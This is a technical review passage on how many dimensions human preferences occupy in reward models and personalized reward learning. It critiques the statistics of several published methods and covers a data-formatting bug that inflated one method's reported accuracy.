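Researchers can look for directions in the numbers that a model uses to represent answers, instead of asking annotators to rate named qualities. This requires only preference data, and it can find qualities that nobody thought to put on a rating form. Published counts range from about three to more than four thousand, mostly because researchers count different things.

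### Decomposed Reward Models

Write the standard reward as $w'\phi$, where $\phi$ is a model's representation of an answer in $d$ numbers and $w$ holds the weights. Each choice of $w$ is a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for many such directions at once. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model, and build it as follows:

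1. Take 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.
2. Run both answers of each comparison through a fixed model and record their representations.
3. Subtract the rejected answer's representation from the chosen one's. Call the difference $z$.
4. Run principal component analysis on the differences, and use each resulting direction as the weights of a separate reward, called a head.

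This gives 2,048 heads for a model based on Gemma-2B and 4,096 for one based on Llama-3.1-8B. For a new user, the method combines heads, giving more weight to those that better predict a few of the user's choices.

Luo and colleagues tested the 100 heads with the largest eigenvalues on two benchmarks, RewardBench and the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) test set. Different heads did best on different qualities. With the Gemma model, head 9 (counting from 0) was correct in 96.4 percent of comparisons about humor, compared with 69.0 percent for an ordinary reward head trained on the same data. Most of the strong heads were numbered below 40.

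### Why 2,048 isn't a finding

Principal component analysis of a table with 2,048 columns returns 2,048 directions, even if the table contains random numbers. The count is the width of the model's representation. Any linear reward is a combination of these directions, but it is also a combination of any other 2,048 perpendicular directions in the same space.

The directions also depend very little on what annotators chose. Principal component analysis starts from the average of $zz'$ over all comparisons. If the winner and loser of a comparison trade places, $z$ becomes $-z$ and $zz'$ stays the same, so the analysis would find the same directions if annotators had chosen at random. (If the analyst first subtracts the average difference, the choices matter, but only through that average.) A large eigenvalue therefore means that the answers differed a lot in some way, even if annotators didn't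 care about the difference, as with the bullet points in the invented dataset.

Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that reward training and principal component analysis find similar directions, though they call the link approximate. They assume that the differences between winning and losing answers average zero, add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the training objective, and approximate the logistic function near zero. This gives $\Sigma w = (2\lambda/c)\,w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, so $w$ looks like an eigenvector. They don't specify the constant $c$, but it is $-1/4$, which would make the eigenvalue negative. A covariance matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w=0$. This makes sense because if winners and losers don't differ on average, the best linear reward gives every answer the same score.

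Without the assumption that the differences average zero, the same approximation gives the weight on direction $k$ as

$$w_k=\frac{2m_k}{v_k+8\lambda},$$

where $m_k$ is the average difference between winners and losers along that direction and $v_k$ is its eigenvalue. A direction matters if winners consistently score higher or lower on it. For a given average difference, more variance makes the weight smaller.

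One likely reason the strong heads came early is that both models in this test were already reward models. Training them to predict choices probably stretched their representations along directions that predict choices. With the Gemma model, head 0 scored 73.5 percent on RewardBench overall, almost the same as the trained head's 73.3. Luo and colleagues also ranked only the first 100 heads, which leaves at least 95 percent of the directions untested. They note that the last directions may be noise.

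### The best of 100 heads

Picking the best of 100 heads on a small test set produces high scores by luck. The reported accuracies for the five RPR categories are consistent with sizes of only 80 to 104 comparisons each. On 80 comparisons, a head that guesses at random scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The best of 100 such heads would score about 64 percent on average. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so an analyst might also try each head in reverse, which would raise the best head's average to about 65 percent.

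All the winning RPR heads scored at least 79.8 percent, so they contain information about preferences. It is harder to tell whether they beat the trained head. In the table, "luck" is the score we'd expect from the best of 100 heads if each were only as accurate as the trained head and made independent errors. All numbers are percentages.

| RPR category | Gemma: trained | Best of 100 | Luck | Llama: trained | Best of 100 | Luck |
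|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 64 | 71.9 | 89.9 | 83 |
| Storytelling | 66.2 | 82.5 | 79 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 93 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7 | 88.5 | 91 | 87.5 | 98.1 | 95 |
| Scientific rigor | 88.1 | 88.1 | 96 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 99 |
| Humor | 69.0 | 96.4 | 81 | 89.3 | 95.2 | 97 |

Five of the ten results exceed the luck column. The gains for user-friendliness with both models and for humor with Gemma are too large to be luck, but the other two results exceed the column by only about three points. This standard is strict, since most of the 100 heads are surely less accurate than the trained one and their errors overlap. The five results that don't exceed the column could still be real, but the data don't show that they are.

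Luck matters less on RewardBench because its categories have hundreds of comparisons each. Gemma's best head raised accuracy on the difficult chat questions from 46.7 to 66.0 percent, also far more than luck would give.

Some heads did best in more than one category. With Gemma, head 9 did best on both humor and user-friendliness (where it tied with head 26), and head 12 on both storytelling and creativity. When Luo and colleagues fitted weights over the heads for each category, the weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humor and for creativity. The five named categories may therefore involve fewer than five distinct directions.

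A better test of the principal components is to replace them with random directions. Luo and colleagues did this for adapting to new preferences. They used 100 heads, with five example choices per RPR category and 15 per RewardBench category. They tried two kinds of random heads, and the table shows whichever did better.

| Model and benchmark | Trained head | Random heads | Principal components |
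|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma, RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama, RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama, RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

The random heads are a fairer comparison than the trained head, which didn't use the example choices. With Gemma on RPR, they account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained. The principal components beat the random heads by more than five points on RPR with both models, but by less than three on RewardBench. Choosing directions by variance therefore helps, but much of the benefit comes from having many directions and a few examples for choosing among them.

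Random directions did much worse in an ordinary language model that hadn't been trained as a reward model, scoring 63.0 percent on RPR, against 74.6 for the trained head and 79.6 for the principal components. The paper reports that the principal components improved on the trained head by 26 percent here, but that figure matches their improvement over random directions. They beat the trained head by five percentage points.

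Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads, though with only three example choices, fewer heads sometimes did better. The best number of heads depends partly on how much data there is to weight them, as the best number of factors does when the aim is prediction. So 100 may not be a count of the useful directions.

### Counting features that predict choices

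*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the ways answers differ, which it calls "measurable preferences", from the differences people respond to, which it calls "expressed preferences". Its method also starts by subtracting one answer's representation from the other's, but then uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using a few features from a fixed list. A language model gives each feature a plain description, such as "uses emojis", and another checks that the description matches. The method uses annotators' choices only after this, in a logistic regression that estimates whether each feature predicts which answer won, after adjusting for length.

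The list has 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical comparison. Movva and colleagues used these numbers for every dataset. They chose them because larger numbers made the features more redundant and harder to interpret while barely improving predictions.

Across five datasets, 47 features significantly predicted choices, or about nine per dataset. This is closer to a count of preference directions than the number of principal components is, but it isn't one, because the regressions test one feature at a time and two overlapping features can both count. Weaker effects also become significant with more comparisons.

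The 32 features capture much of what can be predicted. Movva and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It averaged 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. On average, the features achieved 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84 percent of the improvement possible with the full text representation they came from. The full representation therefore achieves only about 80 percent of the reward model's improvement, so more of the loss comes from the representation than from reducing it to 32 features.

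That representation probably doesn't capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, partly because text representations are unlikely to capture correctness. Their counts therefore describe preferences about fairly subjective conversations.

The features also depend on how the answers were produced. Annotators for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instructions for starting conversations. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and refusals. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and its features are more about content, such as whether an answer recommends eco-friendly options. If a developer's candidate answers never differ in some respect, the choices between them can't reveal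 a preference about it.

### Auto-Rubric's claim of low dimensionality

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe directions in words instead of numbers. Their method, Auto-Rubric, has a language model write criteria, called rubrics, that explain each preference. The model revises the rubrics if a judge using them doesn't pick the preferred answer. The method then chooses a varied subset of all the rubrics. Auto-Rubric stopped after 70 comparisons with about 60 rubrics, which Xie and colleagues attribute to "the low intrinsic dimensionality of human preference criteria".

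To decide when to stop, they convert each rubric into a list of numbers and compute the coding rate of the set $R$:

$$C=\frac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E'E\right).$$

Here $E$ has a column for each rubric, $|R|$ is the number of rubrics, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The rate is higher when the rubrics point in different directions. The method processes ten comparisons at a time and stops when two batches in a row increase the rate by less than 0.002.

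This rule would stop early even if preferences had unlimited dimensions. If the rubrics were completely unrelated, with perpendicular columns of length one, the coding rate of $n$ rubrics would be $\frac n2\ln(1+4/n)$, which never exceeds 2. The 43rd rubric would add less than 0.002, and by about 140 rubrics a whole batch of ten would add less than that. A stop near 60 rubrics is therefore weak evidence about the number of dimensions. However, Xie and colleagues saw the rate fall in the sixth batch. Unrelated rubrics would always raise it, so some of their later rubrics did overlap with earlier ones.

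Finally, the method sorts the rubrics into five broader dimensions, such as factual accuracy and clarity. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points, so all five seem useful. But Xie and colleagues chose the number five in advance.

The small amount of data isn't strong evidence of low dimensionality either, because the judge model could already identify many good answers without the rubrics learned from the 70 comparisons. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 74.4 percent on the benchmark RewardBench 2 without rubrics, 78.9 percent with an existing hand-written prompt and 80.9 percent with the learned rubrics. A reward model trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2 percent.

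### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how evenly variation spreads over the directions in a table, without a cutoff. Take the table's singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues up to a constant. Divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and compute

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right).$$

The effective rank is exactly $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others.

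In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) checked whether named concepts were distinct in a reward model's representation. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of answers, one high in the concept and one low, and the average difference between their representations gave a direction. The directions for eleven concepts had an effective rank of only 3.48. Five of these, all for concepts about quality, had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98.

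So these eleven names don't represent eleven separate directions. But the figure describes only the listed concepts, not the whole representation. When Eldagla and colleagues replaced most of the quality concepts with six about style, the resulting twelve had an effective rank of 5.19. The directions also depend on which language model wrote the examples. When two models wrote examples for the same six concepts, each concept's two directions had an average cosine of 0.67, and the two for repetition were partly opposite. Chance doesn't explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 or more.

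Effective rank can also be much higher than the number of factors. The twelve rated qualities from earlier come from three factors, but with a correlation of 0.5 between factors, their effective rank is 11.1, because the nine directions containing only unique variance count too. Computing the shares from eigenvalues instead of singular values gives 8.1. Anyone who reports an effective rank should say which version they used.

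### Cyclic preferences and the size of a representation

More dimensions let a reward model distinguish more answers, but the preferences between those answers may form a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and no single reward can reproduce it.

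In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from giving different answers the same representation, which groups them together. The agreement cost arises when no single reward can fit the preferences between these groups.

In the cycle above, suppose a small representation gives A and C the same embedding. Averaged over A and C, B wins half the time, so a constant reward fits the merged comparisons exactly. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss is 0.082 bits per comparison. A larger representation that separates all three answers has no embedding loss, but it preserves the cycle. The best reward is still constant, and the agreement cost rises to 0.082 bits.

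Dong and colleagues proved that, as a representation gains dimensions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They also measured both quantities on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The trade-off can't fully explain why the loss rises at high dimensions. In Dong and colleagues' setup, each larger representation keeps all the information in the smaller one. A reward model could ignore the new dimensions and do as well as before, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise. In the example, it stays at 0.082 bits. The increase may come from imperfect fitting, because training has to estimate rewards for more groups of answers when the representation is larger. In their experiments with direct preference optimization, which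 trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group. With that method, extra dimensions could easily raise the loss.

The best dimension in these experiments therefore describes how finely a particular fitting procedure could usefully distinguish answers, not how many qualities people care about. Cycles may also be a small problem in practice. The loss Xing found in Chatbot Arena votes on whole models was only about a twentieth of that in the three-answer example.

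### Stopping rules applied to representations

Little direct evidence shows which stopping rules work for representations. The closest tests apply the rules to questionnaire items, using a model's representation of each item's wording instead of people's answers. *semanticfa* cites a study by Garrido and colleagues in which the items measured six personality facets. Parallel analysis and the Kaiser rule, both applied to principal components, kept too many dimensions and never found six in 500 simulated sets of items. Exploratory graph analysis found six in 43.4 percent of the sets, and in almost all of them once the researchers removed redundant and unstable items. GPT-4o wrote all the items, and the study used only one representation model, so these rates may not generalize.

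One difficulty is that a table of similarities between sentences has no sample size, so analysts can't use the many tests of model fit that require one. Parallel analysis can compare the real eigenvalues with those from random representations, but the comparison is weak because random representations have similarities near zero, while a language model's representations of sentences all tend to be somewhat similar. Among the 50 personality items analysed in *semanticfa*, the lowest cosine similarity was 0.394.

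Even a correct count can be misleading. Psychologists designed those 50 items to measure five traits, and parallel analysis of their wording found five factors. But only three of the factors corresponded mainly to a single trait each. Another consisted of ten items from four traits, all describing the absence of something, as in "I don't talk a lot."

Decomposed Reward Models do have a sample size, since each row of their table is a comparison. With 550,000 rows and 2,048 standardized columns, the formula for random data gives an upper edge of 1.13 for the eigenvalues, so any direction with an eigenvalue much above that would count as more than noise. A trained model's coordinates are usually related, so parallel analysis would probably keep a great many directions.

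These would still be directions in which answers differ, whether or not anyone cares about them. To count preference directions, an analyst would need to randomize the choices in the comparison data instead of the coordinates. The analyst could swap the winner and loser in a random half of the comparisons, record how well each direction predicts the scrambled choices, and keep the directions that predict the real choices better than chance would explain. Neighboring directions may predict the same choices, so the analyst would also have to check how much each one improves the prediction when added to the others.

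## On how many dimensions do people differ?

The directions in a reward model's representation come from comparisons pooled over everyone, so they can't show who disagrees with whom. To study disagreement, researchers need to know which person made each choice. They usually then fit a low-rank personalized reward model, in which everyone shares $K$ functions for scoring answers and each person has their own weights:

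$$r_u(x,y)=w_{u1}\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{uK}\phi_K(x,y).$$

Here $r_u(x,y)$ is person $u$'s reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, and $w_{uk}$ is the weight that person puts on function $\phi_k$. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two answers determines the probability that the person prefers one to the other. Researchers learn the functions from everyone's choices, so they need to estimate only $K$ weights for each new person.

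People can differ on fewer than $K$ dimensions. Suppose we score the four invented answers from earlier with two functions, correctness and shortness, so $K$ is 2. If everyone weighs correctness twice as heavily as shortness, people differ on zero dimensions. If half of them reverse the weights, people differ on one. In general, people can differ on at most $K$ dimensions, or $K-1$ if each person's weights must add up to 1.

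According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), researchers in this area have observed that a low-dimensional space can capture the diversity of people's preferences. But researchers set the number of dimensions, $K$, before they fit the model, so a small $K$ is an assumption unless they also show that a larger $K$ would have performed better if people differed in more ways.

### Models that give each person their own weights

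*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model, which represents each answer as 4,096 numbers. It leaves that model unchanged and learns $K$ weighted sums of the numbers. Bose and colleagues chose $K$ by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, but don't report which values they chose. Each person's weights on the $K$ sums must be zero or positive and add up to 1, so two people can't weight the same sum in opposite directions. If some people like long answers and others dislike them, LoRe needs one sum that rewards length and another that rewards brevity.

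In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) allow negative weights and train the language model together with the functions. They call this a reward-feature model and test it with several values of $K$. Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorization (2025) has the same form and penalizes large weights. According to Freedman, it can estimate a new person's weights from as few as ten comparisons.

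PAL, by Chen and colleagues, uses ideal points, as Coombs did. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes that everyone shares. When Bose and colleagues tested PAL, they chose the number of prototypes by the same search from 2 to 50.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, variational reward factorization (VRF), designed for people who have made few choices. VRF represents each person by a probability distribution instead of a single point, and the distribution is wider when the person's choices are few or contradictory. Lee and colleagues tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 functions. Eight worked best on two datasets and twelve on a third, and accuracy fell only slightly with more functions.

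### Does the best $K$ match the true number?

Researchers can check this on simulated people, as psychologists check stopping rules on simulated tests. Barreto and colleagues made each simulated person like or dislike each of 13 text features, such as length or number of adverbs. Lee and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models score answers and each simulated person's score is a weighted average of those ten scores. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 simulated people from ten concepts and also studied real people.

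| Study | What people differ in | $K$ that predicted best or nearly best |
|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | 13 text features | 32 or more |
| Lee and colleagues | Weights on 10 reward models | 8 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Weights on 10 concepts | 4 |

So the best $K$ can be more than twice the true number or less than half of it. The reward-feature model had to learn its functions from text, and they probably matched the 13 features only roughly, so spare functions helped. In the other two cases, the things that people differed in overlapped. Reward models tend to agree with one another, and the ten concepts correlate. In fact, a single function that people could weigh positively or negatively already predicted 89 percent of the choices made by the 60 simulated people. (Lee and colleagues also never tried ten functions, only eight and twelve.)

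We can't learn the number of dimensions from some simulations. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict people's preferences from traits such as age and education, and assume that only a few combinations of traits matter. Their method did better than alternatives without this assumption, but they had built the assumption into the simulated people, for example by giving their preferences a rank of 1, 3 or 5.

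### Gains on real people

The usual test on real people is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from their own conversations with language models. If people differ in ways a reward model can learn, personalized rewards should predict held-out choices better than one shared reward. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices each reward model predicted correctly in two studies.

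| Model | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| VRF | – | 61.8 |

LoRe beat the shared reward by 8.5 points in the original study but gained nothing in the later test. The two studies used different language models and prepared the data differently, so some disagreement is expected. But the original result was surprising even before the later test, because LoRe was right 71.0 percent of the time both for people it had trained on and for new people, although it had fewer than four comparisons per new person on average. PAL was right 70.8 percent of the time for people it had trained on and 59.0 percent for new people.

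VRF's gain of 1.7 points is small, and information about the person may not account for all of it. VRF also uses a training objective that gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. When Lee and colleagues replaced that objective with the ordinary one, accuracy fell to 58.2 percent, below that of the shared reward.

A personalized model can also fail to beat a shared reward when people do differ. In Lee and colleagues' test on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, the shared reward predicted 90.4 percent of choices. LoRe and PAL both predicted 89.0 percent and reward factorization 87.7 percent, while VRF reached 95.3 percent. LoRe's failure on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that real people agree, since it also failed to beat the shared reward on people who differ by construction.

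The results are more encouraging on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Both teams used data from 40 workers, who had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average. LoRe beat the shared reward in both studies. With 100 training examples per person, its lead was 5.6 points in its inventors' test and 1.8 in the later one. With 150 examples, the leads shrank to 2.8 and 0.8 points. This is odd, because extra examples should make it easier to learn what is particular to each person. Perhaps part of LoRe's gain came from learning the shared preferences more efficiently from little data.

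*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.65 percent on the same dataset, using a larger language model adjusted for each person along shared directions. The paper compares this with 73.25 percent from earlier methods it describes as the state of the art, not with a shared reward trained the same way, so the difference doesn't measure what personalization adds.

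### A formatting error that looked like a preference

When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found a fault in how it prepared the data. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. After the software put both into the language model's chat format, only the rejected answers had brackets, quotation marks and commas around them.

Stray punctuation shifts a text's representation in a consistent way, so a single direction separated the chosen answer from the rejected one in every pair. All of LoRe's functions converged on that direction. The held-out data had the same formatting fault, and accuracy on it was about 98 percent. Someone counting dimensions at this point would have found one and might have concluded that people agree about almost everything.

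Eldagla and colleagues then formatted both answers the same way and dropped the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model that LoRe starts from. They also fixed the code, which was supposed to use that reward model's own scoring direction as a reference but had used an arbitrary column from one of its internal layers.

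Cross-validation couldn't have caught the formatting error, because the held-out data had the same error. Randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers before formatting them would have revealed it. The swap leaves nothing to learn, so accuracy should drop to 50 percent, but with this error it would have stayed near 98 percent.

It isn't clear how much of LoRe's published 71.0 percent on PRISM comes from the error. Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the preprocessing explains why the published accuracies are higher than their own. But a mark on every rejected answer should have helped the shared reward just as much, since one direction is enough to exploit it. The shared reward scored only 62.5 percent in the same table, so the published numbers may come from a different version of the code. LoRe scored only about 60 percent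 in both later studies.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

A personalized model can beat a separately trained shared one because it learned something about individuals, or just because it learned the shared preferences better. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to tell these apart. They write each person's weights as

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u,$$

where $\bar w$ is the same for everyone and $\delta_u$ belongs to person $u$. Weights can be positive or negative. If $e$ is the representation of an answer and $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the $K$ shared functions, the person's reward is $e'V(\bar w+\delta_u)$. Training fits $V$, $\bar w$ and every $\delta_u$ together, with one penalty on the size of the shared direction $V\bar w$ and another on the size of the personal deviations $V\delta_u$. After training, one can set every $\delta_u$ to zero and see how much accuracy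 drops.

The main test used Community Alignment, a preference dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people with at least 50 comparisons in English (median 225) and tried 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 functions. The existing reward model predicted 64.0 percent of held-out choices, and their method did about 3 percentage points better.

All of that gain came from the shared part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing or removing the penalty on the personal part made no difference. The personal part also didn't improve accuracy among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

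Learning weights for new people didn't help either. Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 people, then kept the shared part fixed and estimated only $\delta_u$ for the other 60. With five comparisons per person, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than when they ignored the person's own choices, and with 50 it was still 0.5 points lower.

LoRe did worse on the same data because it overfitted. With the formatting corrected, it was right on 99.5 percent of the training comparisons but 61 percent of the test comparisons, about 3 points below the reward model it started from. Reward Basis Decomposition scored 72.5 percent on the training set and 67 percent on the test set. With one function, LoRe almost matched the reward model it started from, but it fell behind as $K$ grew. The overfitting isn't surprising, because eight functions contain 32,768 weights and the training set had only about 27,000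 comparisons.

### Could the method have found real differences?

A result of zero could mean that people don't differ or that the method can't detect their differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on 60 simulated people with built-in differences. The simulated people all judged the same pool of 1,200 answers and disagreed on 37 percent of the answer pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 percent of held-out choices, while directions fitted to each person's own choices predicted 91 percent. Averaged over four runs, a person's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than a randomly chosen other person's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

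They also planted a preference in PRISM's data by adding a quality to the representations of real answers. Half of the people liked this quality and half disliked it. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent with only 15 comparisons per person, so PRISM isn't too small for the method to find this kind of difference.

But the planted preference was very strong. Even at the weakest level the paper reports, it was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' representations. It therefore made up about a fifth of the total squared difference, in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A real preference for formal language, for example, is probably much weaker.

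In both controls, the planted preferences were directions in the representation that the method searches, so the tests can't show whether that representation contains what real people disagree about. It may not, because it came from one reward model, which its developers had trained on pooled preferences. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without distinguishing between people and refitted only its last layer to each of their simulated people. It did no better than the shared reward, while a model whose functions had learned from individual differences did better. But Lee and colleagues trained their whole language model on data labelled by person, and still gained less than two points on PRISM.

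PRISM also has only about a tenth as many comparisons per person as the Community Alignment sample. This matters less for learning the shared functions than for learning each person's weights. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's training error and its error on new people. Extra comparisons from the same people reduce only the part of the bound that comes from variation within each person. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. But learning a person's weights requires some of that person's own choices, so PRISM's few comparisons per person limit how well a model can learn those weights.

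The Community Alignment result is harder to dismiss. With about 9,000 held-out comparisons, the sampling error in the gain would be roughly a quarter of a percentage point if the personal part changed one prediction in twenty. That is probably small enough to rule out a gain of a full point with this method and representation, but not a gain of a few tenths of a point. Eldagla and colleagues say that weaker or differently encoded preferences could remain.

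### Disagreement or indecision?

A split vote can mean that people have different preferences, or only that each person is undecided. Barreto and colleagues argue for personalization with an example in which 51 percent of people choose one answer and 49 percent choose the other. If everyone has a firm preference, a personalized reward could be right every time, while a shared one could be right only 51 percent of the time. But if each person is undecided and picks the first answer with a chance of 51 percent, the votes look the same and personalization can't help.

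Asking people twice would tell the cases apart. Let $p$ be the chance that a given person picks the first answer, and suppose they don't remember their earlier choice. Then

$$P(\text{same person agrees with themselves})-P(\text{two people agree})=2\operatorname{Var}(p),$$

where the variance is across people. With firm preferences the difference is about 0.5, and with undecided people it is zero. To use this formula, researchers need several people to judge the same pair of answers, and some of those people to judge it again.

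In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetitions in existing data and found 683 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 identical exchanges with ratings at least 15 points apart, they attributed the gap in 25 to people having no real opinion.

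It is hard to say how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues report that ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the 683 cases, and by 23.7 points on average. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if 80 percent of the differences were below 15 points, the other 20 percent would have to average almost 60. They also report that the median person was inconsistent in 56 percent of their own cases, so the true rate may be well above 20 percent.

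People were more consistent in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful the same prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, a person's ratings of them were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. When one prompt was clearly more harmful, people rated it more than 15 points below the other only 8 percent of the time. These ratings don't look like guesses, though there were only seven pairs of prompts in total.

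In PluriHarms, people who rated similar prompts more consistently also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues think this shows that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If people do differ in severity, that is one dimension, and it would cancel out when the same person compares two answers.

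People can also differ in what they value or notice. In Narayanan's study, described earlier, a model judge agreed with experts about news summaries but hardly agreed with crowdworkers about the same ones. Both groups' ratings were reliable, so the groups must have been responding to partly different things.

Even when people differ consistently, they may be interpreting the question differently rather than holding different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently, so asking twice wouldn't reveal the problem. Personalizing the reward would preserve a disagreement that a clearer question might remove.

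The summary ratings imply that people can differ on at least one dimension, but they come from only eight people, too few to show whether there are more. PRISM has enough people, but they held their own conversations, so they rarely judged the same answers. Its table of people and comparisons is almost entirely empty, far emptier than the tables on which stopping rules already failed in the missing-data simulations.

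## What does each mistake do to a system trained on the result?

No stopping rule always finds the right number of dimensions, so anyone who trains a system on that number needs to know how an error would affect the system. Psychologists often consider too few factors a worse mistake than too many. Their evidence comes from simulated questionnaires, where leaving out a factor distorts the description of the data. Training adds another risk, because it changes the system's answers to increase the reward and may make them worse in every way the reward doesn't measure.

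### Damage to the factors

In *The Misspecification of Components and Factors*, a 1990 dissertation, Fava simulated data with loadings of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, samples of 75 to 450 rows, and four, six or twelve variables per factor, then deliberately kept the wrong number of factors. When loadings were 0.6 or 0.8, keeping even the largest number of extra factors lost little information. Leaving out a single factor lost a lot, each further omission lost more, and no condition consistently limited the loss.

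A developer would probably train on each answer's factor scores, so errors in the scores matter more than errors in the loadings. In *The Effects of Underextraction in Factor and Component Analyses*, Fava and Velicer (1996) compared scores from the right number of factors with scores from too few. Extracting too few made the scores substantially worse, though principal component scores deteriorated more slowly than factor scores. In their 1992 study of extra factors, factor scores and component scores still correlated at 0.97 with nine extra factors. This shows that the two methods agreed, but both could have been wrong in the same way.

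de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common factor analysis versus principal component analysis*, tested both mistakes on 18 variables with three uncorrelated factors. They used principal axis factoring with varimax rotation, the combination that Wood, Tataryn and Gorsuch (1996), in *Effects of under- and overextraction on principal axis factor analysis*, had also examined. The table shows the average correlation between estimated and true loadings in 10,000 samples of 50 rows.

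| Number kept | Factors | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.871 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.875 |

Estimating too few factors is worse here, but the differences are modest. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because de Winter and Dodou made the omitted factors weaker than the ones kept. The averages also cover only estimated factors that match a true one, so they don't account for true factors that were missed or false ones that were added.

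Extra factors also caused failures that the table does not show. Impossible estimates (Heywood cases) appeared in 9 percent of the factor analyses with one extra factor and 26 percent with two, compared with under 2 percent with the correct number. With maximum likelihood, the rate reached 86 to 89 percent in three conditions with two extra factors. At least an analyst can tell from these failures that something is wrong.

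With 50,000 rows, the remaining factors were almost perfect in all these conditions. But when the three factors correlated at 0.5 and had uneven loadings, keeping only one gave a correlation of about 0.23, even with that many rows. We'd expect roughly that from a blend of all three, because a single factor that loads on every variable in proportion to that variable's true loading has a correlation of 0.22 with any one factor's loadings.

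A blend can still describe ordinary answers well. In the twelve ratings with φ = 0.8, the average of substance, style and tone correlates at 0.93 with each of them, so one number loses little as long as the three stay strongly correlated. None of these studies trained a system on the factors, and training may weaken that correlation.

### A quality missing from the reward

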